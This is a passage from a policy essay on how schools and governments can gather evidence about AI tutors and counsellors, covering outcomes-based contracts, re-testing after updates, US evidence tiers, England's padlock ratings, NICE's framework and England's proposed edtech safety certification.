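Duval County in Florida signed such a contract with Amira in 2024. It covered about 2,600 pupils who were reading below grade level, and half of the $100,000 price depended on their progress. LA School Report found that more than 1,200 pupils met their goals for reading aloud fluently, which was better than the contract required. This may be a success, but some of those children would have met their goals without Amira.

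An invented contract shows how much this matters. A district buys a reading tutor for 1,000 pupils who scored low in autumn. It pays $50 per pupil whatever happens, and another $50 for each pupil who gains at least 30 points by spring. Without any tutor, 400 of the 1,000 would have gained that much anyway. The vendor's income then depends on the tutor's real effect like this:

| What the tutor really does | Pupils who reach the goal | Fixed payment | Payment for results | Total |
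|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Helps 50 more pupils reach the goal | 450 | $50,000 | $22,500 | $72,500 |
| Helps 200 more pupils reach the goal | 600 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |

A vendor collects $70,000 for a useless tutor and only $10,000 more for an excellent one. Results under the contract are also likely to overstate the product's effect, because the district chose pupils with low scores. Some of them were tired or unlucky on the day of the autumn test and will score higher in spring even if the tutor doesn't help, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

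The remedy is to pay for the difference from a comparison group. The district could give the tutor to 500 pupils chosen at random and pay $25,000 for their licences. It could then pay a bonus of $2,500 for each percentage point by which the tutored pupils' success rate exceeds the others', up to $25,000 for ten points. If the tutor had no effect, the vendor would still earn a bonus by chance, but only about $3,000 on average. A vendor could reasonably object that, with groups of this size, bad luck might cost it money too. Pooling several districts into one contract would reduce the role of luck for both sides.

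So far the clearest evidence for these contracts concerns use. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting (2026), which promotes them, reports that 69% of pupils used educational software as much as recommended, compared with an industry baseline of 5%. That is a big improvement on a real problem, although districts willing to sign such a contract are probably keener than most. By the centre's own figures, vendors have achieved only about half of the agreed outcomes, which suggests that the goals are not all trivial. *Exploring the Potentials of Outcomes-Based Contracting* (2025), a study based on interviews with districts and tutoring vendors, found closer cooperation and better tracking of data, but also complexity and financial risk for the vendors. According to FutureEd, a new Michigan law requires schools to use these contracts if they want money from a $50 million fund for online tutoring.

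### When a result goes out of date

The case for buying now relies heavily on the claim that evidence no longer applies once the model changes. If that were strictly true, it would count against testing in use as well. An update in June that made a trial worthless would also make the spring pilot worthless, and a school renewing its contract in July would know no more than it did a year earlier. Quick tests do have an advantage, because their results have had less time to become outdated. But they are only worth running if some of their results still apply after an update, and in that case some of a trial's results will too.

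How much survives depends on what changed. A logic model is helpful here, because it identifies the steps by which the product is supposed to work. If a change leaves those steps alone, the old result probably stands. For a reading tutor that did well in a trial, a buyer might reason as follows:

| Change | Does the trial result still hold? |
|---|---|
| New colours, faster loading, more stories at the same level | Almost certainly |
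| Speech recognition catches more errors, with the same feedback afterwards | Probably, if no group of children does worse |
| A different language model writes the hints | Unknown until somebody tests it |
| The software reads out a hard word at once, where it used to let the child try again | No, because the child now practises less |
| Pupils work alone, where a teacher used to sit with them | No, even though the software is identical |

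EdReports found companies using studies to advertise newly added AI. Those studies fail this test, because an AI helper can change how pupils practise. Product changes can invalidate evidence about safety more easily than evidence about learning. A small change in a chatbot's instructions is unlikely to move average test scores much, but it could change how the chatbot responds to a frightened child.

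Products also change at very different speeds. Amira Learning says in *Security of Student Data*, an undated statement, that it checks each of its models at least once a year, some more often, and releases an update after each check. The software selects from material that people have already reviewed and never writes its own. If this is still accurate, a one-year trial would cover a few versions of recognisably the same tool. Changing versions are a much stronger reason to buy now and test in use when a tutor is built on another company's general-purpose chatbot.

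The simplest remedy is a version record, in which the vendor logs the date of every change, what changed and which underlying model the product uses. Researchers then label pupils' results with the version the pupils used. Without this, nobody can tell which version a trial tested. A school can also ask the vendor to keep the same version running for a whole trial or school year, apart from urgent safety fixes.

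Vendors can also rerun a fixed set of tests at every update. Bellwether's guide for states suggests requiring vendors to disclose whether they do this. For a reading tutor, the set might be 500 recordings of children misreading a word, 100 of them from children who are still learning English. Suppose the new version catches 470 of the errors, up from 460, but only 75 of those made by English learners, down from 88. The vendor should fix that problem before releasing the update. Someone other than the vendor should keep part of the set secret, so that the vendor can't tune its software to pass. These tests check only the software, so they can't show whether children still learn as much.

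For bigger changes, the contract can list re-test triggers, which are changes that require new evidence. A new language model might trigger an A/B test of the new version against the old one. The Brookings article's cheap experiments are most valuable to a buyer here. If a trial found that the old version beat ordinary teaching by 0.10 SD, and an A/B test with similar pupils finds the new version 0.02 SD behind the old, the new one is probably still about 0.08 SD better than ordinary teaching. That estimate carries the uncertainty of both results, though, and only a large vendor is likely to have enough pupils to detect differences this small.

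American medical regulation offers a working model. Since December 2022, the law has let the maker of a medical device ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan. Under the guidance for AI devices that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan should list the changes the company expects to make, such as retraining software that reads scans to handle images from a new type of scanner. It should also set out how the company will test each change, what results the new version must achieve, and what the risks are. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company doesn't need to apply again to release a listed change that passes its tests. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

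A state could attach a plan like this to its contract for a reading test. The plan would list retraining the error detector as an allowed change, with a pass mark for English learners as well as for all students combined, but it would not allow adding a chatbot. Schools have no equivalent of the FDA, so a state or a group of districts would have to pay people to read the plans and check the results. The approach is also harder to use when the vendor doesn't control the model. Khanmigo relies on OpenAI's technology, and Khan Academy can't list in advance what OpenAI will change. It could promise to stay on a fixed version until the next one passes its tests, but only while OpenAI keeps the old version running.

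## The case for matching the evidence to the stakes

Change control plans, secret test sets and randomised rollouts all take money and staff, and no district could afford them for each of the thousands of digital tools its schools can use. People who want to match the evidence to the stakes would use these methods where a mistake would do the most harm. They would require good trials before putting an AI counsellor in every secondary school, but would let a teacher try a spelling game on a hunch.

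When the stakes are financial, whether a trial is worthwhile depends mostly on how its cost compares with the product's. Suppose a decent trial costs $300,000. That would pay for 60 years of a game that costs $5,000 a year, but only about five weeks of a reading tutor that costs $3 million a year. If there is an even chance that the tutor does nothing, a district that skips the trial saves $300,000 but can expect to waste an average of $1.5 million a year.

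Price is a poor guide to danger. In England, for example, a counselling app can face lighter rules because it is cheap. A buyer who matches the evidence to the stakes has to consider what the product costs, how many children will use it, and how badly it could hurt one of them.

Requiring the same evidence for every product would work worse. A standard low enough for the spelling game would be too low for the counsellor. Raising it to suit the counsellor would exclude the game and most new products, which nobody can study in a school until some school agrees to use them.

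Schools can also require stronger evidence as a purchase grows. The U.S. Department of Education's *Tier 4* and its companion guide, *Tier 3*, describe a fictional district considering a science app. The district first tries the app in four classrooms with 100 pupils. It then compares pupils who use the app with pupils who don't, and two schools vote to let their teachers opt in. Administrators like the results but want a stronger study before they pay for the app district-wide. This approach gives people who want to buy now an early pilot while still meeting sceptics' demand for proof before most children are involved.

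This approach is weak because somebody has to judge the stakes, and they can change after the purchase. For example, a pupil may start confiding in a homework chatbot when the school only has evidence that it works for tutoring, not for counselling.

### The four American tiers

The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, defines four evidence tiers. These are the levels that Instructure used in its count of popular tools. The law sets out the study that each tier needs, and the Department of Education applies further tests when it awards competitive grants. The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) gives both:

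| Tier | What the law requires | Extra tests for competitive grants |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | One well-designed experiment, such as a randomised trial | Full marks from the What Works Clearinghouse, at least 350 pupils, more than one site, no overriding negative effect |
| Moderate | One well-designed quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups without random assignment | A pass from the Clearinghouse, with the same tests of size, sites and negative effects |
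| Promising | One well-designed correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users | None of the above |
| Demonstrates a rationale | Research suggesting that the product is likely to work, and continuing efforts to study it | A logic model that draws on research |

For the top three tiers, the study must also find a statistically significant benefit, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.

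The What Works Clearinghouse is a federal service that reviews education studies against published standards. Only experiments can meet its standards "without reservations", and a trial can lose that rating if too many pupils drop out. A quasi-experiment can at best meet them "with reservations", so it counts as moderate evidence at most. The size and setting requirements guard against a lucky result from one enthusiastic school, although applicants may combine several smaller studies to reach 350 pupils. For strong evidence, the study must also overlap with both the kind of pupils and the kind of setting that will get the product, while moderate evidence requires only one of the two.

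Federal programmes differ widely in the evidence they require. Schools that receive funds under the law's school-improvement programmes must choose something in the top three tiers, as Education Week (2016) explained. Other programmes accept evidence from any of the four tiers, or merely encourage schools to use evidence. Grants for education innovation come closest to matching evidence to stakes. The smallest require only a rationale, the middle ones require moderate evidence, and the largest, advertised in the U.S. Department of Education's *Applications for New Awards* (2023), require strong evidence.

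A district that buys an AI tutor from its own budget doesn't have to meet any tier. The tiers help it sort studies, but it must decide for itself which tier is good enough for each purchase.

### Padlocks in England

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that the government endowed with £125 million in 2011, pays for trials in English schools and hires independent evaluators to run them. It rates how secure each result is, from zero to five padlocks. The starting score is the lowest of three ratings, which cover how the evaluators formed the groups, how small an effect the trial could detect, and how many pupils dropped out. A randomised trial that could detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations starts with five padlocks if it lost under a tenth of its pupils, but three if it lost a quarter. Reviewers can remove padlocks for other problems, such as comparison schools gaining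 access to the program.

Padlocks measure how far to trust a result, whether or not the program worked. A program that made no difference in an excellent trial can have five padlocks, which gives a head teacher a solid reason not to buy it. In the American system, such a program has no tier, the same as a program that nobody has studied.

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) also gives padlocks to broad approaches, such as small-group tuition, based on all the research about them. A vendor could misuse these by claiming that the padlocks for tuition apply to its AI tutor. Even a trial of one program leaves some doubt about why it worked. The EEF's *Changing how we think about 'what works'* points out that evaluators test teaching strategies, training and resources as a package, so it is hard to know which part helped. An AI tutor that copies the feedback from a successful program may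 leave out the part that helped.

### How NICE sorts products

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises Britain's health service on which treatments are worth paying for, and it faces much the same problem with health apps as schools do with AI. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated August 2022) starts from the product instead of the study, sorting products into three tiers by their purpose and the associated risk.

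Tier A covers systems that save staff time or money, such as electronic prescribing. Tier B covers messaging apps, private mood diaries and general health information. Tier C covers products that inform decisions about a person's care, steer those decisions, diagnose a condition or treat one.

NICE's framework has 21 standards. Most apply to every product, but only products in tier C need evidence of effectiveness, and the kind of evidence depends on what the product does. An app that treats a condition needs at least one high-quality study with a comparison group, preferably a randomised trial, and the comparison group should receive the usual care. Software that diagnoses a condition needs a study of how often it agrees with an accepted test. NICE accepts less uncertainty if a wrong answer could lead to death or lasting disability.

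Several of the standards would suit schools. A company and a buyer must agree on how to track performance as the software changes, and a change of purpose calls for a new evaluation. When the purchase is large for the buyer's budget, the company should show that the product is good value. For AI, NICE suggests a "silent mode" trial, in which the software runs on local data but nobody acts on its output. A school could test an AI monitor this way and compare its alerts with what staff already know, as long as someone still acted on any sign of immediate danger.

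A shorter list of 16 standards applies to products entering a programme that will gather the missing evidence. It leaves out proof of effectiveness, results from a pilot, the two financial analyses and a test of whether the system can handle large numbers of users. It keeps every standard on safety, bias and safeguarding. A product can therefore enter a pilot before anyone knows whether it works, but only after the company has met these remaining standards.

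Health-service buyers don't have to use the framework, and NICE warns companies on its framework page that meeting the standards does not amount to an endorsement. Sorting products under the framework looks practical. According to NICE's *Functional classification case studies*, the York Health Economics Consortium classified more than 90 products under the 2018 version. That doesn't show whether the health service bought better apps as a result.

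### A tutor and a counsellor under both systems

The vendors of two hypothetical products, an AI reading tutor and an AI counsellor, each have one study. Each study, conducted across two districts, compares 200 pupils who used the product with 200 similar pupils who didn't. The tutor's users scored significantly higher in reading, and the counsellor's users reported significantly less anxiety. The Clearinghouse has reviewed both studies and passed them with reservations.

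Under the American tiers, both products have moderate evidence. A district could put school-improvement money towards either, and the tiers would give it no reason to be more careful with the counsellor.

NICE's approach separates them at once. The framework does not cover teaching, so a school version would need a new category for the tutor's lessons. The other functions fit the existing groups fairly well:

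| What the product does | Likely tier | Main evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor flags possible dyslexia | C | Agreement with specialists' assessments |
| Counsellor keeps a mood diary that only the pupil sees | B | A successful pilot |
| Counsellor gives personal advice on coping with stress | C | An evaluation in real use |
| Counsellor offers a course of therapy for depression | C | A comparison with usual care, preferably randomised |
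| Counsellor alerts staff to possible self-harm | C | Accuracy against a trusted assessment |

A product with several functions goes into the highest tier that fits any of them, so the counsellor belongs in tier C. NIHR Maudsley Biomedical Research Centre's *Phase 3 evaluation and guidance* says most digital therapies will probably fall into that tier. The counsellor's one study might be enough for the therapy, if the other 200 pupils had the school's normal support. But it provides no evidence about the alerts, just as the tutor's study provides none about the tutor's dyslexia flags.

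A vendor might try to avoid tier C by calling its counsellor a "wellbeing companion". NICE has partly closed this loophole by requiring a product's intended purpose to take account of how people are likely to use it, and by counting personal advice based on behaviour-change techniques as tier C even when the aim is only a healthy lifestyle.

NICE last revised the framework three months before ChatGPT came out, and its safeguarding standard includes no specific test of what a chatbot replies when a child says she wants to die. For products that children use, the standard covers who has access to the platform, why they are suitable, and how the company protects vulnerable users, for example by moderating conversations between them. These checks suit a forum where teenagers talk to one another, but a school version of the framework would have to add a test of the chatbot's replies.

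### What a tier can hide

One favourable study can put a product in any of the top three tiers, and studies that found no effect don't count against it. If a useless tutor is tested in ten trials, the same number as the products in the 2009 software report, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one trial will show a significant benefit by luck. The vendor can then advertise strong evidence, provided that the lucky trial was well run and large enough and none of the others found significant harm. Reliance on single studies seems to be common. An analysis in Education Week (2021) covered spending by one district's central office and four of its schools from federal Title I money, which supports schools with many poor pupils. Over three years, 70% of that money went to programmes backed by just one study.

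The minimum of 350 pupils gives less protection than it seems to. In a simple trial of that size, a result is significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.21 SD, or roughly 0.15 SD if the researchers adjust well for earlier scores. If a tutor's true effect is 0.05 SD, any trial that small which finds a significant benefit must have overstated it at least threefold. This is one reason why later and more rigorous trials often fail to confirm early positive findings, which Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that scrutinises claims about social programmes, says is the usual outcome. In a trial of 20,000 pupils, by contrast, an effect as small as 0.03 SD can be significant, and the tiers set no minimum for how big a benefit must be.

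Defenders of the tiers reply that buyers were never supposed to stop at one study. The U.S. Department of Education's 2016 guidance, *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investment*, tells them to consider "the entire body of relevant evidence", and the 2023 version suggests asking what most studies of a product found. That is good advice, but a vendor can earn the label even if nobody follows it, and a busy superintendent will probably see only the label. America Forward's *Setting the Right Standard* (2026) proposes making the whole body of evidence part of the legal definition for job-training programmes, and Congress could do the same for schools.

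A study's tier also doesn't depend on who paid for it. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, used the Clearinghouse's data to compare evaluations of the same programmes. When a developer had carried out or paid for the study, the average effect was 1.7 times as large as in independent studies, even after they adjusted for other differences. Because both sets of studies covered the same programmes, differences in product quality can't explain the gap.

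Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. A government or foundation that pays for a trial expects a report whatever the result, whereas a company can choose not to publish a bad one, or leave out the tests on which its product did poorly. As a rough guide, a buyer who reads of a 0.17 SD gain in a vendor's study might expect about 0.10 SD from an independent one. That ratio is an average, and applying it would be unfair to an honest vendor. The paper recommends a better remedy, preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before the trial starts so that outsiders can see if any results are missing.

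Rejecting every study that a vendor paid for would be a mistake, because few districts can afford to fund their own. A sensible buyer would accept vendor funding for a study but insist that an outside team choose the test, analyse the scores and publish the result whatever it is.

The lower tiers are weaker than their names suggest. In the department's example of promising evidence, pupils decide for themselves whether to use the science app, and adjusting for factors such as demographics can't account for differences in enthusiasm. For the lowest tier, the supporting research doesn't have to be about the product. If earlier studies found that children read better when an adult corrects them, the maker of almost any tutor that corrects children could write a plausible rationale.

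Supporters of the lowest tier fairly reply that every product starts without results, and that a rule demanding them would prevent the first study. The law also requires continuing efforts to examine the product's effects, so a vendor that never runs a study shouldn't keep the label. The problem is calling such products "evidence-based", which most people would take to mean that somebody had shown they work. America Forward suggests a separate name, "evidence-building", along with real differences in funding or flexibility between the tiers. A school that saw that name on a reading tutor would know it was helping to test the product.

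The tiers barely test for harm. A study loses its place in the top two tiers if it finds an overriding negative effect on a relevant outcome, but the department defines a relevant outcome as one that the product is designed to improve. For the counsellor, that might be anxiety. If the app also led some pupils to stop confiding in adults, the researchers wouldn't have to measure this, and the product would keep its tier. Promising evidence doesn't require even this check, so a product could qualify with one significant benefit and one significant harm in the same study. Rare harms would usually go undetected even if researchers looked for them. If the app does serious damage to one user in 1,000, a study with 200 users would have about an 82% chance of including nobody harmed in this way.

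Congress wrote the tiers to rank evidence of benefit, so it is unfair to fault them for not being a safety standard. But a district could mistake "strong evidence" for a judgment on the whole product. The tiers may be all that a buyer needs for a spelling game, but an AI counsellor should also pass a separate safety test before the pilot.

### Who pays for the evidence

Graded evidence only helps if somebody produces it. In the United States, the main public funder is the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Department of Education, which also runs the Clearinghouse. In February 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, cancelled 89 of the institute's contracts. The team claimed savings of $881 million, but according to FutureEd the real savings were probably much smaller, because many of the projects were nearly finished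 and mostly paid for. Governing's *Under Court Pressure, Feds Restore Some Education Research Initiatives* reported that 101 research and statistics contracts had been cancelled by June, and that the department planned to restore 20 of them.

The institute also lost 161 staff in two months. *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding* (Sawchuk and Lieberman, 2026) described the institute's first research grant competition in more than 15 months, part of a plan to award about $250 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Money was not the main obstacle, since Congress had kept up the institute's funding and the department still had not spent 76% of its 2025 research and development budget at the end of June 2026. *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* (Lieberman, 2026) reported that Congress's investigative arm found in December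 2026 that the administration had made the cuts without a clear rationale or concrete plans.

The Clearinghouse is still operating, though perhaps not for long in its present form. In mid-2025 the department planned to keep the website but not pay for new content. That plan changed, and by February 2026 the Clearinghouse had completed 271 new study reviews in about four months, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026).

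Later that month Amber Northern, whom the department had brought in to review the institute, recommended that the Clearinghouse stop reviewing individual studies. The EDU Ledger's *Federal education research agency has lost touch with classrooms, internal report warns* says a review can take up to three years. Northern wants the Clearinghouse to concentrate on practice guides, which advise teachers on methods. In Soldner (2026), *Reimagining the Institute of Education Sciences*, the institute's acting director agreed that the guides should remain a focus but did not say whether the reviews would end.

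Teachers like the guides, and a review that takes three years is not much use for software that changes every few months. But buyers of AI products would lose something important, because the guides cover methods rather than the products vendors sell. A district that wanted an official opinion on a vendor's own trial might have no way to get one. Under the federal grant rules, a guide's recommendation can count as strong evidence for a practice. A vendor whose tutor follows that practice may be tempted to claim the same rating, even if nobody has checked whether the software does it as well as a teacher.

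Research on AI in schools is still growing. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies of generative AI in education that were designed to measure cause and effect, up from 20 in its March review. Five of the new studies tested student-facing AI in American schools, where the earlier review had found none. Accelerate, which funded the LitLab study, has supported ten AI tools for a year, nine of them with comparison groups and outside researchers. Bronson (2026), in *What a Year of Generative AI in Real Classrooms Is Teaching Us*, reports that the hardest obstacles were data-sharing agreements, ethics approvals and the cooperation of partners, rather than anything to do with the software. A state could cheaply remove much of the data-sharing obstacle by writing one standard agreement for all its districts.

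Boston University's EVAL challenge, a competition for AI products for schools, drew 32 applicants. In March 2026 the university chose Amira for a randomised trial that its researchers will design. The trial will look separately at English learners and pupils with disabilities (Boston University, 2026), which could help to settle the argument over accents in New Mexico. Three of the university's schools and institutes sponsor the group behind the challenge, and the group works in partnership with companies. The university did not say in its announcement who will pay for the trial, and buyers should find out before they rely on the result.

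In England, the Department for Education committed more than £1 million to an EdTech Impact Testbed, which gives schools free use of new tools while evaluators study them. Its *Expression of Interest* (2025) describes a nine-month pilot with 6 to 12 weeks of testing and "light-touch" evaluation. The testing is long enough to find out whether teachers save time or pupils can use a tool, but probably too short to show whether children read better, unless the effect is very large. Cumiskey's *Ministers plan to appoint edtech evidence checkers* describes an earlier plan, from before the 2024 election, under which expert committees would have checked vendors' evidence and published their decisions. Checking existing studies costs far less than running new ones, but it is only possible when such studies exist.

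None of these programmes focuses on AI counsellors. The English testbed covers workload, learning and the inclusion of pupils with special needs. The American institute's new priorities include literacy, science and mathematics, certain disabilities and preparation for work. Catherine Bradshaw, dean of the education school at Johns Hopkins University, told Sawchuk and Lieberman that she hopes the institute will add mental health. Until it does, a district that wants a trial of an AI counsellor will have to persuade a health-research funder to pay for one, or let the vendor pay for the trial but not control it.

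## The case for certifying safety first

Pupils have to use an AI counsellor before a trial can show whether it helps, so somebody must first decide that it is safe enough to try. People who want certification first would give that decision to experts, who would check each product once on behalf of every school. Only products that passed could enter classrooms, and proof that they improve learning or wellbeing might follow later.

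The best argument for certifying safety first is that schools can't do the checking themselves. To find out how a chatbot answers a child who mentions suicide, testers have to hold hundreds of conversations with it, in slang, in several languages and with bad spelling, and someone who understands suicidal teenagers has to read the replies. If 2,000 schools each spent two working days looking at the same chatbot, they would use about 30,000 hours in total, and hardly any would get beyond a demonstration and a privacy form. A specialist team would learn far more in 1,000 hours.

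Safety results also carry over from school to school better than learning results. An AI tutor's effect on reading scores depends on the teacher, the timetable and what the pupils would otherwise be doing. Whether it helps a 13-year-old hide an eating disorder depends mostly on the software, and much less on local settings and slang.

It makes sense to check safety first because a bad reply to a child in crisis can do lasting harm. Most safety tests can also be done with adults playing the pupils, whereas measuring learning requires real pupils. NICE also puts safety before proof of benefit. England's Education Secretary said "It isn't effective unless it's safe" in the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*.

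Students seem to agree. *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (Davies, 2026) describes a series of discussions in which students wanted proof that AI tools were safe, accurate and fair before schools used them, and expected the government to provide it. Nobody currently provides that proof, and the Council of Europe finds little independent evidence that AI products for education are effective or safe.

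### What England's standards require

England already has a list of requirements that experts could check. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) set out the first product safety standards for companies that sell generative AI to schools. The department's *Generative AI* (2026), an update dated 19 January, added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The standards are guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow them, except where the standards draw on existing laws, such as data protection law.

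Some of the requirements are specific enough for an outsider to test:

| Requirement | A possible test | What the assessor must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hints come before answers | Demand the answers to 200 problems in different ways and count the full solutions | Whether a pupil has made a "genuine" attempt |
| Filtering lasts through a whole conversation | Make the same harmful request in the second message and in the sixtieth | What is harmful at a given age |
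| The safeguarding lead gets alerts | Try to activate the product without entering a contact, then stage a disclosure and time the alert | How fast is fast enough |
| The product does not pose as a person | Search thousands of replies for phrases such as "I think", and look for names and avatars | Whether a role-play exercise justifies an exception |
| Pupils cannot bypass the time limit | Try to bypass it | How long the limit should be |

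(The safeguarding lead is the member of staff responsible for child protection.)

A test of this kind would catch a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request at the start of a conversation but gives in after an hour of friendly chat, which a short demonstration would miss. The alert test could also expose a gap outside the software. If the 14-year-old who can't face tomorrow types her message at eleven on a Friday night, the alert may go out within seconds but sit unread until Monday. The Department for Education asks for high-risk alerts to arrive "within an agreed timescale" but leaves the school and the supplier to set it.

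The rule against posing as a person could affect many products. The department wants suppliers to avoid names, avatars and characters that might make a product seem like a person, except in short exercises such as practising a conversation in French. Amira has a human name and avatar, but the standards for generative AI may not apply to it because it doesn't write its own text. Los Angeles's chatbot Ed, which was represented by a smiling sun, would have been harder to square with the rule. Davies suspects that many of the tools schools are now trying or using don't meet the new standards.

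A requirement can be easy to test and still rest on uncertain evidence. The department expects products not to show "complete worked examples by default", because a pupil who gets the whole solution may stop thinking. That is a sensible worry about homework, but psychologists have often found that beginners learn more from studying a worked example than from struggling with a problem they don't yet understand. A tutor that opened a new topic with one good example might teach better and fail the check. The department allows exceptions, but the only one it gives is reviewing what pupils already know, which doesn't help a beginner. This rule is about teaching, so it needs the same kind of trial as any other claim about teaching.

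Under the mental health section, products that pupils use should look for signs of distress, including talk of self-harm, sudden increases in requests for help, spikes in use at night and repeated refusals to end a session. A homework chatbot that did this would contain an AI monitor, which buyers could easily miss. The department sets no limit on false alarms and no minimum share of real cases that the software must catch. A pupil who revises at midnight before every exam could be flagged to the safeguarding lead. Certification that tested only whether the chatbot can send alerts would not show how often those alerts are wrong.

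AI counsellors need their own criteria because they fit the department's standards badly. The department expects products to avoid engaging pupils in conversations about personal or emotionally sensitive subjects, but those conversations are a counsellor's job. Taken literally, the rule would keep AI counsellors out of English schools. The department may not have intended this, but emotional support is not among the seven uses it names. It also wants replies to distressed pupils to be "non-validating", presumably so that a chatbot never agrees with a child who says nobody would miss her. A good human counsellor might still tell her that it makes sense to feel sad, and an assessor would have to decide whether a chatbot could do the same.

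Other requirements give an assessor very little to measure. Companies should carry out "sufficient testing" with a realistic range of users, but a company that tried its chatbot on six pupils and another that ran 50,000 simulated conversations could both say their testing was sufficient. Companies should also offer "robust" protection against jailbreaking (tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules) and make "every effort" to reduce the risk of long-term harm to children's development.

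Suppliers can already use this vagueness. Nine days after the updated standards appeared, Teachmate (2026), which sells AI tools to teachers, announced that it complied with them. It calls its testing "rigorous" and says that teachers and specialist user groups try out each tool before the company signs it off. That may all be true, but the passage on testing doesn't give the number of tests, the pass mark or any results, so a head teacher can only take the company's word for it.

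Numerical thresholds would fix much of this. An assessor could replace "sufficient testing" with, say, 500 staged conversations in which a pupil hints at self-harm, and require an alert within five minutes in at least 490 of them. People would rightly argue about that figure, because it allows the software to miss ten of the conversations. At the moment, suppliers can decide how many misses are acceptable without telling anyone.

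Shared examples would help with requirements that can't be expressed as numbers. *Call for Submissions*, from the Oxford University group AIEOU, invites people to send in imagined AI products and conversations that clearly meet the standards, clearly fail them or are hard to judge. If two assessors disagree about the same borderline conversation, the rule needs rewriting before anyone bases a certificate on it.

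The standards even include something close to an efficacy test. Suppliers should support any claim with "robust and transparent evidence" and show that their product satisfies its stated purpose. If that purpose is to help 12-year-olds learn fractions, this ought to mean a study showing that the product does so. However, the department doesn't define robust evidence, so one supplier could offer a randomised trial and another a survey showing that teachers like the product.

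### The scheme under consultation

On 10 November 2026 the Department for Education opened a consultation on a certification scheme for edtech and AI products in England. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) lists AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special needs, and management information systems, which hold records such as attendance and marks, among the products covered. Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026) adds filtering tools and reports that the department would run the scheme in-house. Joining would be voluntary at first, but ministers may make it a legal requirement if too few companies take part.

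Certification would focus on safety. Companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", as Tes reported, which is much harder to check than whether an attendance database encrypts its records. Lucas traces the proposal to a report in which the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found recurring gaps in edtech companies' compliance. The checks may focus too much on data protection, because assessors can do most of that work on paper. The Digital Futures Commission's *How do our EdTech Certification criteria emerge from our work* argued that compliance with data protection law is not enough, and that certifiers should also look at cybersecurity, equality and accessibility.

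The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten edtech platforms, told a parliamentary committee that existing approaches rely on documents and don't test whether systems operate safely in real conditions. This is its main worry, and it wants independent auditors to examine how the systems behave. The English standards would allow assessors either to review documents or to test behaviour. For example, the standards ask companies to publish a mental health crisis protocol. An assessor could just confirm that the protocol exists, but a real safety check would simulate a crisis to see whether the company follows it.

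Safeguarding monitors would stay outside the scheme at launch. That leaves a large gap, because a school can't easily find out for itself which children a monitor misses. The UK Safer Internet Centre's older accreditation scheme for school filtering systems has the same gap. Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* repeats the centre's warning that accreditation covers filtering but not monitoring, and is "not a guarantee". Schools still have to test what they use. Oddly, under the new scheme a homework chatbot could earn a certificate partly for spotting distress, while a product that does nothing else couldn't apply for one.

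If the Department for Education ran the scheme itself, it would have a conflict of interest, because the government is paying companies to develop AI tutors and would then decide whether AI tutors were safe. An arrangement used elsewhere in government would reduce the problem. Under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Certification scheme for the UK digital identity and attributes trust framework*, officials write and interpret the rules, but separate bodies certify the services. Those bodies must be approved by the UK Accreditation Service or be going through its approval process. The Department for Education could likewise own the edtech scheme and leave the testing to accredited assessors with no stake in the result.

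Some critics want the scheme to be compulsory from the start. 5Rights' *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* attacked an earlier stage of the policy, when ministers would promise only to "consider consulting" on certification. The charity, which campaigns for children's rights online, wants enforceable standards. A voluntary scheme has a weakness, because the companies most likely to fail are the least likely to apply. Schools would also struggle to interpret a missing certificate, because the product might be dangerous or its maker might not have applied yet.

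Instead of compelling companies, the government can tell schools what they may buy, and it has recently done something similar. BESA, the British Educational Suppliers Association, says academy trusts must now bring their contracts for management information systems into line with a government framework by September 2027. A rule that trusts could buy only certified chatbots for pupils would soon persuade most companies to apply for certification. The rule should cover the products that could do the most harm first, and should take effect only after assessors have worked through the first queue of applications, because otherwise schools would have nothing to buy.

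Suppliers want to know what the scheme will involve. BESA's *Member Roundtable with the DfE* advertised a meeting in September 2026 at which companies could question officials about technical requirements and help make the scheme "proportionate, and deliverable". The association has also complained about the government's framework for management information systems. It argues that a department that sets contract terms and then judges suppliers' performance is regulating the market, and should offer the usual safeguards, such as published thresholds and a right of appeal. It seems fair to expect the same safeguards from a certification scheme, because losing a certificate could put a small company out of business.

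Cost is likely to be the hardest problem for small companies. Suppose a proper check of a chatbot costs £20,000. A company that sells to 5,000 schools could recover this by charging each one £4, but a company that sells to 50 would have to charge £400. If the smaller company updated its chatbot every month and needed a full check each time, it would have to pay £240,000 a year. Few small companies could pay that, and some would stop making updates, including those that fix safety faults.

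The department could make certification cheaper without weakening the standard. Assessors could run a shared set of test conversations on each new version and repeat the full check only when a re-test trigger occurs. Public money could cover part of the first check for small companies. A certificate that lasted three years regardless of changes to the product would cost even less, but the product in use would soon differ from the one assessed. The Department for Education already expects companies to test new versions for safety before release, but nobody outside those companies checks that they have done so.

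### Should certification cover learning as well?

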